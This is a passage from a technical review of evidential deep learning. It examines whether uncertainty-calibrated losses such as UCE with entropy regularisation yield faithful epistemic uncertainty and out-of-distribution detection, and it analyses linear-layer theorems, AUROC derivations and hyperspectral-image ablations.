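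Theorem 3 applies to no positive λ even if the entropy in the theorems is read as Shannon entropy. That reading is a possible defence, since the paper's list of symbols uses that name and Shannon entropy is indeed zero for a point mass on a finite grid. But the theorem requires λ to be no larger than a certain ratio for every distribution that is not a point mass. The numerator is a lower bound on the loss saved by moving all the probability to the mean, and the denominator is the distribution's entropy. For a distribution with probability 1 − ε on one list and ε on another, the saving falls in proportion to ε as ε shrinks, while the entropy falls only in proportion to ε log(1/ε). The ratio can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, which leaves only λ = 0, the case Theorem 1 already covers.

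Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Jürgens, which states that a point mass no longer minimises the expected loss once the objective includes the regulariser. This agrees with Shen and colleagues and conflicts with Theorem 3. The broader claim that point masses minimise evidential losses still appears in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results and cites both groups of proofs for the claim. It uses an entropy term and early stopping to prevent the collapse, although at the optimum an entropy term with any positive weight is enough on its own.

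A separate problem is that the simulation in the 2022 paper does not match the paper's formulas. Bengs and colleagues computed the optimal prediction for a coin under squared error with an entropy term, and measured its entropy on a grid of 1,000 bins, where a uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.97. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the average entropy fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. In the formulas, the entropy term applies to every toss, so the sample size cancels out and the entropy should stay roughly constant.

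The figures instead fit an objective with one entropy term for the whole sample. The optimum of that objective depends on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 6.53. The results for λ = 10⁻⁵ are all zero and do not fit this pattern, but overall the simulation appears to have used a different objective from the one in the theorems.

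That other objective works much better for a coin, because cross-entropy plus a single entropy term with λ = 1 has exactly the Bayesian posterior as its optimum. With one entropy term for each of N tosses, setting λ to 1/N gives the same result. Bengs and colleagues considered letting λ shrink as the sample grows, but objected that the uncertainty would then still come from outside the loss. Setting λ is harder for photographs, which usually appear only once each, because the correct value depends on how many other training images count as evidence about a given image, and the loss contains no information about that.

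### Whether another loss could do better

These results concern particular losses, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could reward honest reporting of epistemic uncertainty. They built on the idea of a proper scoring rule. A loss is proper if reporting one's true beliefs minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% minimizes the expected loss only by reporting 70%.

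A Dirichlet-based classifier outputs a distribution over class probabilities, but the loss compares it with a single label, so the loss cannot be strictly proper. Suppose one forecaster's belief about a coin is Dir(1, 1) and another's is Dir(50, 50). Both expect heads with probability 0.5. Because the loss depends only on the report and the label, any given report has the same expected loss for both forecasters. If Dir(1, 1) were the single best report for the first forecaster, it would also be the single best report for the second, who would then do better by misreporting. The argument applies to any loss computed from one predicted distribution and one label.

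UCE is not even weakly proper, because a forecaster who believes Dir(2, 2) has a lower expected loss when reporting Dir(50, 50) (0.698) than when reporting Dir(2, 2) (0.833).

The theorem in the 2023 paper is somewhat stronger, and part of it is too broad as stated. According to the theorem, a loss cannot be even weakly proper if it is continuous and is lower exactly when the observed class has a higher mean probability. With two classes, squared error at the mean of the reported distribution is a counterexample. It meets both conditions, and an honest report always attains the lowest expected loss. But every other distribution with the same mean attains it too, so the loss does not reward reporting the right spread. The practical conclusion therefore holds despite the error.

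Shen and colleagues accept the result but consider its scope rather limited. They point out that existing methods minimise a KL divergence between the prediction and a target distribution, a form the 2023 paper does not analyse. This is a good objection for distillation, where the target comes from the predictions of several trained models. The training signal then contains whole lists of probabilities, the kind of observation that Bengs and colleagues say a meaningful loss would need.

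The objection fails for entropy-regularised UCE, as Shen and colleagues' own equivalence shows. The target in the reverse-KL form depends only on the label and ν, so for a fixed ν the divergence is a function of the predicted distribution and one label. This is the type of loss that the 2023 paper considers. Writing it as a divergence adds no information about the model's epistemic uncertainty.

### Comparison with retrained classifiers

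To say that a model's epistemic uncertainty is wrong, we need some account of what it should have been. Jürgens and colleagues proposed a reference distribution, which is the distribution of predicted probabilities at x that we would get by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size and training an ordinary classifier on it. It is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set. They don't present it as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture and the training method, but it gives the Dirichlet a definite target.

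The theorem about regularised losses is weak. It states that, for any source of data, the optimal prediction differs from the reference for some λ and some input. In most cases λ = 0 already satisfies this, because the optimum is then a point mass. The theorem doesn't rule out that a better λ would make the optimal prediction match the reference at every input.

For a fair coin tossed 100 times, the reference is the distribution of the observed frequency of heads, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. Setting λ = 0.01 in the formula Dir(1 + η/λ) gives Dir(51, 51), which has a standard deviation of 0.049. Apart from small differences in shape, one well-chosen λ can therefore represent epistemic uncertainty correctly for one coin. Using a single λ for many inputs is a problem because it gives every input the same total evidence, while the reference is typically narrow where training data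 are dense and wide where they are sparse.

Jürgens and colleagues compared the two on a problem with one feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and two classes whose probabilities varied smoothly with that feature. They approximated the reference by training on 100 resampled datasets. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives a total evidence of 100 whether there are 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. In the experiment, the entropy term widened the very narrow intervals of plain UCE, but the result still differed substantially from the reference at all three sizes. The difference was greatest for feature values above 0.5, where there were no training data. It persisted when λ was changed over several orders of magnitude.

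### Consequences for detection

The theorems describe the optimum only where training data can occur, and neither UCE nor the entropy term constrains outputs elsewhere. For example, with two classes and λ = 0.1 again, three networks could all give the optimal output on every ID input, with a vacuity of 2/12, and differ only in their outputs on OOD inputs.

| Output on every OOD input | OOD vacuity | ID vacuity | AUROC |
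|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1) | 1 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Dir(11, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Dir(101, 1) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0% |

All three reach the lowest possible loss. Their epistemic uncertainty on ID data is equally unfaithful, since it would not shrink with more data, yet one detects OOD data perfectly and another ranks every pair in the wrong order. The theorems therefore neither imply that detection will fail nor give any reason to expect it to work.

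Constant evidence on ID inputs could even help OOD detection, though it makes the model's epistemic uncertainty less faithful. Suppose a model's evidence did count relevant observations, and a rare but legitimate kind of input had appeared only five times in training. With two classes, its vacuity would be 2/7, or 0.29, and a detector might flag it along with unfamiliar inputs. A model at the optimum for λ = 0.1 gives rare and common kinds of input the same vacuity, and any input with less than 10 units of evidence has higher vacuity than both.

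This advantage depends on the score used for detection. Suppose the classifier assigns Dir(6, 1) to an OOD input. Its vacuity is 0.29, above the 0.17 of every ID input, so vacuity ranks it correctly. Its differential entropy is −0.96, which is higher than the −1.49 of a clear ID input but lower than the −0.56 of an ID input whose label is a fair coin flip. A detector that used differential entropy would therefore rank the ambiguous ID input as more unfamiliar than the OOD input.

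Shen and colleagues explain the good detection results in the literature by comparing these models with an energy-based detector that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. That detector uses the sum of an ordinary classifier's exponentiated outputs, which plays the same role as S. Training pushes the sum above one threshold on ID examples and below another on OOD examples. Training a Prior Network with OOD data does nearly the same thing, drawing S towards C + ν on ID inputs and towards C on OOD inputs. Entropy-regularised UCE draws S towards C + 1/λ on ID inputs but has no target for S on OOD inputs.

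## Theory of where a trained evidence layer places unfamiliar inputs

When training includes no target for OOD inputs, their evidence depends on how the network extends what it learned from ID inputs. In their 2024 paper on hyperspectral images, Yu, Lou and Chen analyzed a simple case and found that UCE training produces low evidence only near the boundary between the classes. A 2025 paper from the same group proves that almost the same model can detect OOD inputs nearly perfectly. The results are compatible because the 2025 theorem assumes that the OOD inputs lie on the class boundary.

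### A single linear layer with two classes

Yu, Lou and Chen analyze only the last layer of the network and take its input, the feature vector z computed by the earlier layers, as given. The last layer computes one weighted sum, m = w·z + b. The evidence is e^m for the positive class and e^(−m) for the negative class, so the boundary is where m = 0. They assume that the two classes are equally common and that their features follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around each mean. Placing the midpoint between the classes at zero does not restrict the analysis, since one can always move the origin.

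The average UCE loss has no simple formula here, so Yu, Lou and Chen minimise an upper bound instead. The two evidence values always multiply to 1. On a correctly classified point, the correct class has more than one unit of evidence and the wrong class has less than one. S is then below e_y + 3, and the digamma rule gives

UCE < ψ(e_y + 3) − ψ(e_y + 1) = 1/(e_y + 1) + 1/(e_y + 2) < 2/e_y

For a positive example, 2/e_y is 2e^(−m), and m follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The average of e^(−m) is then the exponential of half the variance minus the mean. Doing the same for negative examples and averaging over the two classes gives

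exp(−w·μ + wᵀΣw/2) · (e^b + e^(−b))

The second factor is smallest at b = 0. The derivative of the exponent with respect to w is −μ + Σw, which is zero at the minimum, so the solution is

w = Σ⁻¹μ, b = 0

This is also the solution of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method that separates two classes along the direction in which their means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. After training, the layer's output for an input depends only on one number, the LDA score μᵀΣ⁻¹z.

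Let d² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so that d is the distance from the midpoint to either class mean, in standard deviations of the LDA score. When d = 2, about 2.3% of ID inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The outputs along the line through the class means are as follows.

| Feature vector | Evidence, positive class | Evidence, negative class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
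| 0.5μ | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| μ (class mean) | 55 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 2μ | 2,981 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

Yu, Lou and Chen divide the feature space into three regions. OOD inputs in a band around the boundary, which they call the detectable region, get less evidence than ID inputs. OOD inputs with scores similar to those of ID inputs get similar evidence. Inputs beyond the class means get more evidence than ID inputs. Multiplying z by a factor δ raises the evidence for its class to the power δ, so evidence grows without limit along any straight line that crosses the boundary. For example, the evidence is 55 at μ and about 163,000 at 3μ.

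The band also extends infinitely along the boundary, so it contains points arbitrarily far from the data. Low evidence in this model therefore indicates closeness to the boundary rather than distance from the training inputs. The Iris example of Ulmer and colleagues fits this pattern, because the nearly flat distribution was at a point roughly equidistant from the three species.

Vacuity in this model adds nothing to the predicted probability. S equals (1 + e^m)(1 + e^(−m)), and the mean probability of the positive class, p, is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the same function of m that an ordinary two-class classifier uses. It follows that

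vacuity = 2p(1 − p)

Ranking inputs by vacuity is therefore the same as ranking them by how close p is to 0.5. An ordinary classifier with the same weights would detect the same OOD inputs, and an ambiguous ID input would look like an unfamiliar one.

The formula also shows that vacuity never exceeds 0.5, because each class has one unit of evidence at the boundary. Yu, Lou and Chen say that evidence is zero at the boundary, which is true with a ReLU activation but not with the exponential that their theorem uses. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

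They make a more substantial mistake in saying that the distance between the class means has no influence on the evidence because it is not a factor in w or b. That distance is twice the length of μ, and w is Σ⁻¹μ, so doubling μ doubles w and squares the evidence at any fixed point. The evidence at a class mean is e^(d²), which is 2.7 for d = 1, 55 for d = 2 and about 8,100 for d = 3. Their claim is true only of the direction of w, which stays the same when only the length of μ changes.

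### Detection rates at different positions

The regions alone do not show how well the model would detect a given group of OOD inputs. The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, gives the AUROC under the same assumptions.

Suppose the OOD inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean tμ and the same covariance Σ. At t = 0 they are centered on the midpoint, at t = 1 they have the same distribution as the positive class, and at t = 2 their mean is twice as far from the midpoint as the positive class mean, in the same direction. Let X be the LDA score divided by d for a positive ID input, and Y the same quantity for an OOD input. Then X is normal with mean d, Y is normal with mean td, and both have variance 1.

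Vacuity falls as the absolute value of the score rises, so the model ranks the pair correctly when |Y| < |X|. This is the same as X² > Y², or

(X − Y)(X + Y) > 0

The two factors are independent normal variables with variance 2 and means (1 − t)d and (1 + t)d. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, their probabilities of being positive are

A = Φ((1 − t)d/√2) and B = Φ((1 + t)d/√2)

The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so

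AUROC = AB + (1 − A)(1 − B)

Negative ID inputs give the same result, because only the absolute value of their score matters.

| Mean of OOD inputs | AUROC, d = 2 | AUROC, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 86% | 97% |
| 0.5μ | 75% | 86% |
| μ (class mean) | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5μ | 24% | 14% |
| 2μ | 8% | 2% |

The same trained layer can detect OOD inputs well or rank almost all of them as more familiar than in-distribution inputs, depending on where the OOD inputs lie along one line. Separating the classes further makes the classifier more accurate and improves detection for t between −1 and 1, but worsens detection outside that range.

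The formula applies to OOD inputs with any mean ν, on or off this line, with t = μᵀΣ⁻¹ν/d². Shifts that leave the LDA score unchanged therefore do not change the AUROC. For example, with two uncorrelated features of variance 1 and class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), OOD inputs centred on (0, 100) give an AUROC of 86%, the same as inputs centred on (0, 0). Inputs centred on (2, 100) give 50%, although the second feature alone would be enough to detect all of them.

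The AUROC also depends on how spread out the OOD inputs are. If they are centred on the midpoint but have three times the standard deviation of each ID class, the AUROC at d = 2 drops from 86% to about 48%, because many of them lie beyond one of the class means. An unfamiliar group that contains several different kinds of object could easily be this spread out.

### The two theorems of 2025

Yu and colleagues (2025) reuse this model and add an explicit OOD class with mean zero and covariance Σ, which is t = 0 in the notation above. They state in Theorem 1 that, for any error ε, a layer that minimises the same upper bound gives an OOD input higher vacuity than an ID input with probability greater than 1 − ε, if the class means are far enough apart.

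The proof places a threshold halfway between the OOD mean score of 0 and the positive-class mean score of d². Both distributions have standard deviation d, so the threshold is d/2 standard deviations from each mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable is far from its mean, gives each score a probability of at most 4/d² of being on the wrong side of the threshold. The probability that at least one score is on the wrong side is therefore at most 8/d².

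This is a very cautious estimate. To guarantee an AUROC of 90%, Chebyshev's inequality requires a d of about 9, while the exact formula requires only about 2.3.

Theorem 1 is correct for the layer it describes, but its optimistic conclusion depends on t = 0. As d grows, A and B both approach 1 for inputs between the classes (−1 < t < 1), so the AUROC approaches 100%. For inputs beyond the classes (t > 1), A approaches 0 while B still approaches 1, so the AUROC approaches 0% and the ranking is almost completely reversed. The 2024 paper includes a warning about inputs beyond the classes, which the 2025 theorem does not cover.

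Theorem 2 concerns what Yu and colleagues call the probe, a small network that predicts only the total evidence S. If the existing classifier assigns probability q to the correct class, the UCE loss is ψ(S) − ψ(qS), which falls steadily toward −log q as S grows.

The theorem shows that the probe can approach this lower limit without using its input. The probe's first layer has two units, each of which takes the exponential of a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Yu and colleagues set all the feature weights to zero and the constants to n and −n. The second layer adds the two units, so the total evidence is e^n + e^(−n) for every input. If q is 0.9, the limit is 0.105. The loss is 0.120 at n = 0 and 0.108 at n = 3, when the total evidence is about 20. As n grows, the loss on every training node approaches that node's limit.

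All inputs then have the same vacuity, so every pair of an OOD and an ID input is tied. This is why the theorem gives a probability of zero that an OOD input has higher vacuity than an ID input. A tie usually counts as half when computing AUROC, so the AUROC is 50%, not the 0% that a complete reversal would give.

Theorem 2 is an existence result. Many other settings of a flexible probe also approach the lower limit, including some that rank OOD inputs correctly, and the theorem does not establish which one gradient descent will find.

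One reason to still expect worse results from the probe than from the linear layer is that the probe does not tie evidence to class probabilities. In the linear layer, one number controls both, so a prediction near 0.5 always comes with low evidence. When the class probabilities are accurate, the excess loss is about 1/(2S) for both clear and ambiguous inputs, so a network can get the full reduction in loss by raising evidence equally for all inputs.

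Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, also prove that when the loss includes a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the optimum has the same vacuity at every ID input. Equal evidence is then the only optimum on ID inputs, whereas under plain UCE it is one of many ways for the probe to approach its limit. The simplest network with that optimum outputs the same total evidence for OOD inputs, which would again give an AUROC of 50%.

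### Which assumptions matter

In the 2024 theorem, Yu, Lou and Chen minimise an upper bound, 2/e_y, instead of the UCE loss itself, and justify this by calling the bound tight. They show that the difference between the bound and the loss vanishes as evidence grows. But both go to zero, and the ratio of the bound to the loss approaches 2. At m = 3, the bound is 0.100 and the loss is 0.050.

The derivation of the bound assumes correct classification. The bound also holds for misclassified points, but it is much looser. If m is 3 but the correct class is the negative one, the loss is 3.6 and the bound is 40. Minimising the bound therefore penalises confident errors far too heavily and produces weights that are too small.

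For these Gaussian classes, the true log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other class) are 2μᵀΣ⁻¹z. The log-odds of the layer's mean prediction are m, which the bound sets to μᵀΣ⁻¹z, half the true value. At a class mean with d = 2, the layer gives the correct class a probability of 98.2% instead of the true 99.97%.

Minimising the UCE loss itself corrects this almost entirely. At any given z, the m with the lowest expected loss matches the true log-odds to within about 0.02, so the best w is close to 2Σ⁻¹μ. The direction of w does not change, because for a given variance of m, the average loss is lowest when the class means are as far apart as possible, which is again the LDA criterion. Vacuity ranks inputs by the absolute value of m, so doubling w does not change the ranking, and the AUROC table holds for the loss as well as the bound.

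The 2024 theorem also assumes separable classes, so that the optimal layer classifies every point correctly, but two Gaussians always overlap. With d = 3, about 0.13% of ID inputs are still on the wrong side of the boundary. Conversely, if a finite training set is separable, UCE has no finite minimiser, because scaling up w always lowers the loss. The formula for w describes overlapping populations. A network that fits its training data perfectly keeps increasing its evidence until training stops, and the direction of its w need not be exactly Σ⁻¹μ.

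Yu, Lou and Chen acknowledge that unequal covariances would change the solution and that the theorem may not extend to models that compute evidence from feature density.

The assumption with the largest consequences is that the two classes share one set of weights with opposite signs. A standard evidential classifier has separate weights and a separate constant for each class. Consider the following outputs, where K is a positive number and a is any vector:

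e₊ = K·exp(a·z + μᵀΣ⁻¹z)

e₋ = K·exp(a·z − μᵀΣ⁻¹z)

As K grows, S grows without limit and the ratio of the two Dirichlet parameters approaches exp(2μᵀΣ⁻¹z), the true odds. The average UCE loss therefore approaches its lowest possible value for every choice of a. But the total evidence contains the factor exp(a·z), so the choice of a can change the ranking of inputs by total evidence almost arbitrarily.

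With a = 0, the ranking is the same as in the shared-weight layer, and detection improves as the classes separate. With a = Σ⁻¹μ, the evidence for the negative class is K for every input, and total evidence rises steadily from the negative side to the positive side. OOD inputs around the midpoint then get less evidence than most positive inputs but more than most negative ones. The AUROC for detecting them is exactly 50% at any distance between the classes, including distances at which Theorem 1 would imply near-perfect detection.

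This calculation is not in either paper, and it does not show that training finds such solutions. For a fixed large K, the loss is slightly lower with a = 0 than with any other a, so training that treats the classes symmetrically may stay near the favourable ranking. This advantage shrinks as K grows because the loss is already close to its limit. Theorem 1's guarantee therefore depends partly on the architecture. Theorem 2's conclusion that the loss can reach its limit without a useful ranking also applies to a standard evidential layer.

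Yu, Lou and Chen briefly discuss separate weights for overlapping classes and redefine the detectable region as the points where both evidence values are below 1. This region is the overlap of two half-spaces, and it can extend to infinity or be empty. When a = 0 and K is above 1, no point has both evidence values below 1, so a fixed threshold on evidence would fail. A relative ranking would still succeed because inputs near the midpoint rank as the most uncertain.

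### Behaviour far from the data

The unlimited growth of evidence in the linear layer resembles an older result about ordinary classifiers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied whole networks, not just the last layer. A network built from linear layers and ReLU activations divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, each output changes linearly with the multiplier, at its own rate.

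Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between outputs. If the slopes differ, the gap between the largest output and the others keeps growing, and the probability of its class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions in the final region, a condition they consider very weak. Dividing the outputs by a constant before the softmax does not prevent the effect, because the differences still grow without limit.

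The theorem does not apply unchanged to evidence, because evidence depends on the outputs themselves rather than their differences. If at least one output rises along the path, its evidence grows without limit and vacuity approaches 0. If all outputs fall, all evidence disappears, the Dirichlet becomes flat and vacuity approaches 1. An evidential network can therefore be uncertain far from the data in a way that a softmax network cannot. The shared-weight layer prevents this because one of its two outputs must rise whenever the other falls.

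Separate outputs can all fall along the same direction, but such directions can be rare. If the slopes came from ten perpendicular weight vectors, all ten outputs would fall together in only one of every 1,024 directions. If the weight vectors added up to zero, the slopes would too, so the outputs could not all fall together. How common these directions are in practice depends on the architecture and training.

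Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to several uncertainty scores, including the entropy of the prediction and the disagreement between several networks. They increased a single feature instead of the whole input, which suits tabular data such as medical records, where one measurement can be extreme while the others are normal. Under mild conditions, the predictions approach fixed values as the feature becomes more extreme, so the uncertainty levels off. Their plots on synthetic data show large areas of constant certainty outside the training data, interrupted only by the decision boundaries. This matches the band in the 2024 theorem. Their scores did not include vacuity, which would usually drift towards 0 or 1 in the regions they describe.

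Pandey and colleagues give a more favourable account, in which the Dirichlet prior and the KL penalty are intended to produce high epistemic uncertainty away from training data. The prior adds 1 to each Dirichlet parameter. In the linear model, this keeps the Dirichlet broad around the boundary, as Pandey and colleagues also mention, but it makes almost no difference beyond the class means, where evidence runs into the thousands. The penalty acts only on training inputs, so it can affect other inputs only through the weights it changes.

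The growth is easier to stop. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* adds a cosine prototype layer to control the size of the evidence. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a feature vector with that of a stored vector for each class and ignores its length. If evidence depended only on this similarity, an input at 2μ would get as much evidence as one at μ, instead of fifty times more as in the table. This would remove the reversed ranking along that line, but the amount of evidence would still not distinguish the unfamiliar input from the familiar one.

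Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every output approaches zero, so the softmax probabilities approach uniform. If a ReLU activation converted the same outputs to evidence, the evidence would approach zero and vacuity would approach 1 because of the architecture, whatever the training loss.

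Hein and colleagues point out that the theorems about infinite distance don't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. For photographs, it matters more where the network places realistic unfamiliar inputs in its feature space.

### Where trained networks put unfamiliar inputs

Experiments with ordinary losses suggest that many unfamiliar inputs land close to the origin of the feature space rather than beyond the known classes. The appendix of *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that, in image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, images from unknown classes had shorter feature vectors on average than images from known ones. Using this length alone as the detection score worked remarkably well, and softmax normalisation noticeably weakened detection. Softmax divides by the sum of the exponentiated outputs,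 which removes information about their overall size that total evidence would retain.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a related pattern on eight image and text datasets. They measured how far each test set had shifted by how well a separate, simple model could tell it from the training data. As the shift grew, the network's predictions moved closer to a constant. This constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, that solution is the overall frequency of each class.

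The proposed mechanism resembles the case t = 0. Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. They found that as the distortion increased, the product of the weights and the features in the network's later layers became smaller, because less of each feature vector lay in the directions that the weights respond to. The constants in each layer then dominated the output. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

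The finding by Kang and colleagues does not contradict that of Hein and colleagues, who followed inputs to infinity, because Kang and colleagues tested bounded images and ordinary text. It makes the placement in Theorem 1 more plausible than it looks at first. But the origin of a real network's feature space need not be the midpoint between its classes. The two coincide in the 2024 and 2025 models because Yu and colleagues shift the features.

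None of the networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments used UCE, which has a different optimal constant output. With two equally common classes, that output divides the evidence evenly, and the loss keeps falling as total evidence grows. If UCE-trained networks followed the same pattern, strongly shifted inputs would move towards an even prediction with very high evidence. The entropy of the mean prediction would flag these inputs, but vacuity would not, because it falls as total evidence rises.

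The optimal constant output under entropy-regularised UCE is finite, with total evidence 1/λ. The same total evidence minimises the loss on every ID input, so a network that reverted to this constant on OOD inputs would assign ID and OOD inputs the same vacuity.

The shared-weight layer avoids this outcome because it cannot produce high evidence for both classes at once. With b = 0, a feature vector near zero always gives about one unit of evidence for each class. In a layer with separate constants b₁ to b_C and exponential activations, the same vector gives evidence of e^(b_c) for class c, and UCE can increase these constants during training. Short feature vectors then produce high vacuity only if the evidence from the constants alone stays below what typical ID inputs receive.

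## Experiments that isolate the loss

Many networks can reach a low loss, and theory does not settle which of them gradient descent finds. Researchers address this more directly with ablations, in which they train the same network several times and change only the objective. Yu, Lou and Chen ran ablations on graphs, as did Yu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues ran theirs on photographs and on points in a plane.

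### The Pavia ablation

Yu, Lou and Chen compared two networks on the University of Pavia hyperspectral image, which has nine classes of ground cover, leaving out either bitumen or self-blocking bricks (classes 6 and 7 in the dataset). The evidential graph network mixes each pixel's features with those of linked pixels, then outputs the evidence directly. The graph posterior network computes evidence from feature density, as Posterior Networks do, then spreads it along the links. They trained both on the UCE loss, with or without added terms. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and accuracy covers ID pixels only.

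| Network and objective | Bitumen: AUROC | Bitumen: accuracy | Bricks: AUROC | Bricks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, UCE alone | 72.7 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Evidential, distance-based teacher | 74.8 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Evidential, total variation | 84.0 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 75.5 |
| Evidential, unmixing | 90.8 | 74.3 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| Evidential, unmixing and total variation | 89.0 | 77.4 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
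| Posterior, UCE alone | 30.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 64.4 |
| Posterior, entropy | 39.4 | 66.1 | 74.6 | 64.9 |
| Posterior, total variation | 61.1 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 61.0 |
| Posterior, unmixing | 90.2 | 54.7 | 90.6 | 58.7 |
| Posterior, unmixing and total variation | 90.4 | 54.7 | 92.9 | 66.1 |

When trained with UCE alone, the evidential network detects both classes well above chance, so the loss does not make detection fail completely. The posterior network, trained with the same loss, ranks bitumen as more familiar than most in-distribution pixels. With this loss, the two architectures differ by 42 points, which is more than the difference between any two objectives within the evidential network.

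The two older remedies, an entropy term and a distance-based teacher, do little here. The entropy term raises the posterior network's score on bitumen from 30.6% to 39.4%, but the standard deviations are 7.7 and 16.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The teacher is a fixed estimate of how much evidence each pixel should get, based on how many labelled pixels lie near it in the graph. A KL term pulls the network's Dirichlet towards that estimate. This helps only if OOD pixels are further from the labelled pixels than ID test pixels are. Used alone as a detector, the teacher scores 59.8% on bitumen and 57.0% on bricks.

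The teacher's performance also depends heavily on the bandwidth of the distance kernel, which determines what counts as near. With shadows as the unseen class, its AUROC is 96.4% at a bandwidth of 1 and 6.5% at a bandwidth of 10. At a bandwidth of 0.1, almost every pixel has high vacuity, and the AUROC is 50%.

### Unmixing and total variation

The ground area in one hyperspectral pixel often contains several materials, and the pixel's spectrum is then roughly a weighted average of their spectra. Recovering the weights is called unmixing. Yu, Lou and Chen use the fact that beliefs and vacuity add up to one, as such weights do. They treat the belief b_c as the share of known material c, and the vacuity u as the share of one unknown material. If m_c is the spectrum of known material c and m_o that of the unknown one, the penalty for a pixel with spectrum x is

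‖x − Σ b_c m_c − u m_o‖²

The known spectra come from a separate unmixing method. The unknown spectrum starts as a random guess, and training alternates between updating the network and recalculating m_o as the spectrum that best fits all pixels at their current vacuities:

m_o = Σ u(x − Σ b_c m_c) / Σ u²

where the outer sums run over pixels.

Suppose there are three wavelengths, two known materials with spectra (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an unknown one with spectrum (0, 0, 1). If the classifier assigns a pixel of the unknown material 10 units of evidence for the first class and none for the second, the belief in the first class is 10/12 and the vacuity is 2/12. The reconstruction is then (0.83, 0, 0.17) and the penalty is 1.39. With no evidence for either class, the vacuity is 1 and the penalty is 0. The UCE loss has no term for this pixel because the pixel has no label.

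Yu, Lou and Chen state that, for a pure pixel of the unknown material, gradient descent on the penalty always lowers total evidence. Their proof assumes a single known class "without loss of generality", but the result does not extend to two. In the example, adding one unit of evidence to each class raises the total from 10 to 12 and lowers the penalty from 1.39 to 1.36, because a mixture of two wrong materials fits slightly better than one. The penalty is still lowest at zero evidence, which is the right answer, but gradient descent does not always approach it directly.

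The term cannot help if the unknown spectrum is a mixture of known ones. A material with spectrum (0.5, 0.5, 0) fits perfectly with equal beliefs and almost no vacuity. Yu, Lou and Chen make a similar point about nearly parallel spectra. Bitumen has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the known materials. The similarity is nearly 0.9 for the oak and broadleaf hammock class in an image of the Kennedy Space Center. For that class, unmixing changes the evidential network's AUROC from 64.6% to 64.4%.

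Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences in vacuity between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels. It adds spatial information that the graph lacks, because the graph links pixels with similar spectra wherever they are in the image. Absolute differences allow sharper boundaries than squared ones, since one large jump adds no more to the sum than many small steps with the same total. The term works best when the unseen class forms compact patches. In an image of the University of Houston, adding it to unmixing raises the evidential network's AUROC from 91.0% to 97.3% for artificial turf, which is concentrated in a few places. For sidewalks, which are spread out, the AUROC falls from 78.3% to 77.1%.

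### How typical the Pavia gains are

Yu, Lou and Chen chose bitumen and bricks for the ablation because both networks already detected the other two Pavia classes, painted metal sheets and shadows, almost perfectly. The choice is sensible, but it means the gains in the ablation are larger than in most of the paper's other tests. Across the full results, which cover twelve left-out classes in three images, unmixing improves the evidential network with its teacher by 18 points on bitumen and by at most 2.3 points on any other class.

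The gain on bricks also differs between the two sets of results. Unmixing raises the evidential network's score from 80.5% with the teacher to 86.7% in the ablation, but from 84.5% to 85.2% in the full results. The posterior network benefits more broadly, with gains of about 50 points on bitumen and, at the Kennedy Space Center, about 60 on hardwood swamp and 20 on graminoid marsh.

The evidential network fails most clearly on hardwood swamp, where it scores 17.3% with its teacher, 19.5% with unmixing and 41.9% with both unmixing and total variation. Even with both, it ranks most swamp pixels as more familiar than ID pixels. This is consistent with OOD inputs lying beyond the class means, but Yu, Lou and Chen did not check where the swamp pixels fell in feature space.

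A higher AUROC can come with lower classification accuracy. Unmixing lowers the posterior network's accuracy from 66.1% to 54.7% when bitumen is the unseen class. The evidential network's precision is also low, so most of the pixels it flagged as bitumen would be false alarms. Its AUPR is 4.1% with UCE alone and 10.9% with unmixing, despite an AUROC above 90%. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 2.5%, the share of test pixels that are bitumen.

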